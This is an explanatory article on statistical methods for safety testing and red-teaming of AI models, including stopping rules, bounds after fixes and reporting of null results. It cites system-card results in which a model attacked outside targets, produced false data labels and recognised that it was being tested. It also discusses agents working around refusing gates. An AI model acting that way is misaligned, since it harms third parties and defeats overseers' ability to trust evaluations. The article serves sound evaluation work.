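Developers see test results as they come in. They may stop early because the results look good, run extra trials after a failure, or fix the failure and start again. Each of these choices changes what the final count means, so developers need rules for them before the first trial.

### Why early looks raise the error rate

An A/B tester who checks a fixed-size test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant difference has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. The risk is higher because a chance difference counts as a result if it is significant at any check, even if it would have faded by the end of the test.

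Checking results before a safety test ends can raise the risk of false certification. Suppose a tester with a 1% target recalculates the 95% upper bound after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. The system can pass after 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. Each of these plans is valid if the tester chooses it in advance, but checking after every trial lets a system with a 1% failure rate pass 9% of the time within 628 trials and 12% of the time within 1,000. With no limit on the number of trials, the system would almost certainly pass eventually.

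Checking results before the planned trials are finished is harmless if it can't help the system pass. For example, a tester whose plan requires 299 trials without a failure can stop at the first failure, because the system can no longer pass.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1, and stops testing when the ratio is low or high enough.

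Suppose an unsafe system fails 1% of the time, an acceptable one fails 0.1% of the time, and the tester allows a 5% chance of error for each. A clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a failure multiplies it by 10. The system passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails the test when it reaches 19, which is 0.95/0.05. A system with no failures therefore passes after

ln 19/ln(0.999/0.99) = 326 clean trials,

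and each failure adds ln 10/ln(0.999/0.99), or about 254 more.

| Failures so far | Clean trials needed to pass | When the latest failure ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | |
| 1 | 580 | Never |
| 2 | 835 | Within the first 185 trials |
| 3 | 1,089 | Within the first 440 trials |

A fixed plan with the same limits on both errors takes 628 trials and allows two failures. The sequential test takes about 415 trials on average if the failure rate is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%. Most of the saving is on acceptable systems, because a tester using the fixed plan can also stop testing a bad system at its third failure, after about 290 trials on average. The sequential test takes longest when the failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%. At 0.4% it averages more than 500 trials, and some runs exceed 1,000, so the tester should set a maximum and report only an upper bound if the test reaches it.

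The earlier zero-failure test needs 299 clean trials, only 27 fewer than the sequential test needs when no failures occur, but it rejects 26% of systems with a 0.1% failure rate. The sequential test rejects about 2% of them, because a system that fails once can still pass.

Wald's limits are approximate, and here the risk of false certification is 5.1%. Requiring a ratio of 1/20 instead of 1/19 keeps that risk below 5% and raises the number of clean trials needed from 326 to 332.

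### Bounds that hold whenever testing stops

Testers who can't specify an acceptable rate in advance or don't know when their money will run out can use an anytime-valid bound, which keeps its stated confidence level however they decide to stop.

Imagine a gambler who bets that a system fails less than 1% of the time. The gambler's money grows by about 0.9% after each clean trial and shrinks by 90% after each failure. If the true rate is 1%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches that level at any point, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. With no failures, this takes 332 trials, the same as in Wald's test, because the gambler's money is one divided by Wald's ratio.

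The ordinary zero-failure test is equivalent to betting everything that the system never fails. This bet reaches the threshold sooner, after 299 trials without a failure, but loses everything at the first failure.

The evaluator can repeat the bet against every possible failure rate. After each trial, the highest rate the bets have not yet ruled out is an upper bound on the true failure rate. Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends them to evaluators who want to stop as soon as a model's score is precise enough.

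Some confidence sequences are very wasteful when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that adds a margin of

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)]

to the observed rate after n trials, where δ is the allowed error. With no failures and δ = 5%, the margin takes about 32,300 trials to fall to 1%, nearly 100 times as many as the gambler needs. The formula gives the same margin whatever the failure rate, although counts of rare failures vary much less than counts of common ones.

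### Testing again after a fix

Red-teamers routinely keep testing after the system has changed. They find a failure, the developer fixes it, and testing resumes on a slightly different system. Online experimenters seldom do anything similar, such as changing a page halfway through a test and continuing with the same count.

Suppose the developer starts a new round after every fix and reports only the last round, in which 299 trials had no failures. If none of the fixes worked and the system still fails 1% of the time, each round has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. The chance of at least one such round in ten is 40%. On average, the developer would get one after about 1,900 trials and 19 failures. A report of "no failures in 299 trials" would be accurate, but the full record would show a failure rate of about 1%.

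The developer can protect against this by dividing the 5% allowance for error among the rounds, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous round's share for each later one. The total stays below 5% however many rounds there are. For a 1% target, the first round needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505. Each fix therefore adds about 69 trials to the next round, which costs little when trials are cheap.

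Whether earlier trials still count after a fix depends on what the fix could have changed. A filter that only blocks answers can't make a clean trial unsafe, so an upper bound on the old system's failure rate also holds for the new one. The bound has to include the failure that led to the fix. One failure in 2,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.24%. Dropping that failure because the filter now blocks it would lower the bound to 0.15%. But the developer built the filter to block that answer, so blocking it is no evidence that the filter will catch others.

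Filters on agents are more complicated, because an agent may try something else after a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out which logged runs remain valid after a developer tightens the gate that approves an agent's actions. They replay each run through the new gate up to the first step where its decision differs from the old one:

- If the gate never decides differently, the logged result still counts.
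- If the gate would have ended the run, the log settles the outcome, provided it records whether any harm came before that step.
- If the gate would have refused the action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what happens next. The developer has to rerun the agent from a saved copy of that moment, find similar cases in the log, or allow for the worst.

In one experiment, 7,200 logged runs were not enough to decide whether either of two retry gates was acceptable. Rerunning only the runs that each gate blocked led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. When the log showed whether harm had occurred but not when, the upper limit on harm under a gate that ends runs was up to 2.5 times as high as when the timing was known. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When the agent was told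 about the gate, the predictions were wrong.

Retraining the model is a more drastic fix because it can change the answer to any prompt. Earlier clean trials are then evidence only about the previous version, so the developer needs a full new round of testing. Rerunning the prompts that caused failures shows whether the fix works on those prompts, but the new round should use fresh ones. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers.

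Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid restarting the count by bounding the chance that the next trial will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A failure counts as seen if an existing fix would stop it. Their method uses a hypothetical gambler who bets that new kinds of failure are rare. Many new kinds usually appear early on, which would ruin a gambler who bet from the start, so they average over gamblers who start betting at different times.

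The method was tested on about 5,000 sessions of people working with coding agents. An AI judge and a clustering program had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. In repeated simulations, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When an AI labelled the sessions and people checked only some of its verdicts, the number of human labels fell to 896, but the test needed 8,943 sessions.

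A 10% chance of a new kind of failure in each session is a very loose limit for a dangerous system. New kinds kept appearing in these sessions because the failures were so varied. Li and colleagues also point out that their bound ignores how harmful the unseen failures are. The bound covers fixes that remove failures without introducing new ones, since every trial has to come from the same system. It also requires someone to judge correctly which failures each fix would stop.

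### One budget for two kinds of harm

Suppose a developer has $1 million to test a chatbot before release. The developer worries that it will write scam messages, which people would request about a million times a month, and that an expert will get it to give detailed instructions for a biological weapon. The developer would tolerate 1,000 scam messages a month, so the target for scams is 0.1% of these requests. All figures in this example are assumed.

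| | Scam messages | Weapon instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One answer to one request from recent traffic | One expert working alone for two weeks |
| Cost of a trial | 5 cents | $20,000 |
| Target | Failure rate of 0.1% | A flaw as hard to find as those in the controls |
| Risk of false certification | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation allowed for | 0.1, in groups of five | 0.1, between all campaigns |
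| Grader | Automated, and a person checks every flag | Specialists who read each expert's report |
| Positive control | Older model that fails 1% of the time | 20 versions with a known flaw put back |
| Passes after | 8,500 clean trials, and 4,500 more for each failure | 26 clean campaigns |

For the scam test, the developer samples up to five requests from each user. Requests from the same user tend to have the same outcome. The correlation between them was 0.1 on an older model, which gives a design effect of 1.4. The grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, so the lower limit for its sensitivity is 71%. A system at the 0.1% target would therefore produce confirmed failures in at least 0.071% of trials.

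The developer uses Wald's test to compare that rate with an acceptable rate of 0.01%. Half of the 5% allowance is already assigned to the grader's sensitivity, so the system passes only when the likelihood ratio falls to 1/40. This takes 6,063 independent clean trials, or about 8,500 after multiplying by 1.4. The multiplication is approximate, but it was conservative in the earlier clustering examples. An acceptable system usually passes after about 11,000 trials, which cost less than $600. A system fails if it has three confirmed failures in roughly the first 2,700 trials, or four in the first 5,900.

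The developer also runs 2,000 of the requests on the older model. At a 1% failure rate and 80% sensitivity, this should produce about 16 confirmed failures. If it produces two or three, something is wrong with the test.

Expert campaigns take nearly all of the money, and setting a target failure rate for them would be useless at this price. If 26 campaigns all fail to break the system, the upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is 11%. At that rate, about 11 of 100 such experts would break it. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 campaigns without a success and $600 million.

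The developer can still learn whether the system has the kind of flaw that experts can find. To measure how often experts find such a flaw, the developer makes 20 control versions of the chatbot and puts a different known flaw back into each. The developer mixes the control campaigns with the first campaigns on the new system and doesn't tell the experts which version they have. Specialists assess all the reports in the same way, so any successful attack on a control that they fail to recognise lowers the measured success rate, and the plan needs no separate allowance for grading misses.

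The number of campaigns on the new system depends on the result. Here too, half of the 5% allowance covers the uncertainty in the measured rate.

| Controls broken | Lower limit for the success rate | Clean campaigns needed if independent | Clean campaigns needed with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 9% | 41 | About 900 |
| 10 of 20 | 27% | 12 | 26 |
| 15 of 20 | 51% | 6 | 8 |

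The correlation accounts for flaws that are unusually hard to find and for experts who know the same published attacks. The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which the developer can't measure well with 20 controls. Hiring experts with different methods is therefore probably a better use of the money than hiring more experts with the same ones.

If the experts break ten controls, the 46 campaigns cost $920,000. The remaining $80,000 pays for the scam test and for the people who label known failures, check flags and read reports. If the experts break only five, the developer should stop and report that the procedure can't support the claim.

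The test of the new system ends as soon as a break is confirmed. This makes the plan strict, because even if each campaign had only a 1% chance of breaking the system, experts would have a 23% chance of breaking it at least once in 26 campaigns. After a fix, a second round takes at least 26 new campaigns, so the budget covers one only if the break comes within the first few campaigns. The developer should decide before the test whether to respond to a later break with more money, a delayed release or a separate safeguard.

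If neither test finds a failure, the developer can justify these two statements:

- We found no scam messages in 8,500 answers to requests sampled from last month's traffic. A model that writes them for 0.1% or more of such requests would pass this test at most 5% of the time.
- No expert obtained weapon instructions in 26 two-week campaigns. If the system had a flaw about as hard to find as those in our controls, all 26 would have missed it at most 5% of the time, assuming a correlation of no more than 0.1 between campaigns.

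The second statement gives no failure rate, and neither covers a model that behaved well because it recognised the test.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine public reports on models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Together, the reports included only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

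OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra does better in places by giving counts for several tests in which Astra rarely or never failed, including some run by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The bounds in the table follow from those counts if trials are independent and grading is perfect.

| Behaviour | Failures | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
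| Harmful act that is part of a broader plan, in replayed coding tasks | 0 | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
| False data labels, after a warning about the harm they cause (Apollo) | 0 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| False data labels, without the warning (Apollo) | 17 | 10,000 | 0.26% |
| Attacks on outside targets, with internet use more explicitly ruled out (UK AISI) | 2 | 500 | 1.3% |

The warning and the rule about internet use strongly affect the results. Without the explicit rule, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulations. A report that gave only the lower figure, from simulations with the rule, would omit how Astra behaved without it.

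Apollo does not regard its low counts as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had three days for testing, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. The upper bound of 1 in 6,700 is therefore far more precise than Apollo thinks its tests can support.

Other zeros are harder to interpret. Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked its action, and it never attacked the honeypots in the hacking test, but the text of the card does not give the number of runs for either result. The upper bound would be 1.5% for zero events in 200 runs and 0.15% for zero in 2,000. In simulated office work, the card lists 0.0% for destructive actions, which could mean no failures or a few in a very large test.

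*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. It also cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined over time.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance deals mostly with automated tests of ability. NIST's January 2026 draft guide covers automated benchmarks and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST said it expected to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In August it released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until October. That draft covers assessing the real-world impact of AI systems.

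The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK and the US, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators use power analysis and choose numbers of test items and trials that balance power against cost. It also recommends comparing automated grading with human judgements, and recording every change to a test and its effect on the results. These steps would improve a red-team campaign too, but the document excludes red-teaming and does not cover how to interpret results. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separately proposes principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

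Kaur's reporting template covers red-team tests that find nothing. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in separately for each model and kind of harm. The fields include the unit of a trial, the exact counts, a bound adjusted for correlation, and the strongest claim the result supports. If the failure is too rare to test for, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur also wants developers to register their targets, sampling methods and decision rules before they decide whether to release a model.

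Kaur writes that developers already have all the data the template requires. They do have the counts, but they probably don't have the elicitation rates, because measuring how often a campaign breaks an unsafe system took 20 campaigns and $400,000 in the example above. A developer without these rates can still publish everything else and leave those fields blank.

### A reporting checklist

A reader can work out what a null result is worth if the report gives:

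- the harm, the scoring rule, the version of the model and the safeguards that were switched on;
- what counted as one trial, how the testers drew the trials, and which kinds of real use they left out;
- the target failure rate or, for a comparison, the minimum detectable effect, with the error rates, the stopping rule and the date when the developer fixed them;
- the exact number of failures and trials in every round, including rounds before a fix;
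- what each fix changed and which earlier trials the developer still counts;
- the number of separate templates or experts, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation assumed;
- the grader's sensitivity, and how many known failures the testers used to measure it;
- how often the same procedure found the flaw in a positive control;
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test;
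- the upper bound or, for a comparison, the confidence interval for the difference, and one sentence on how bad a system could be and still pass.
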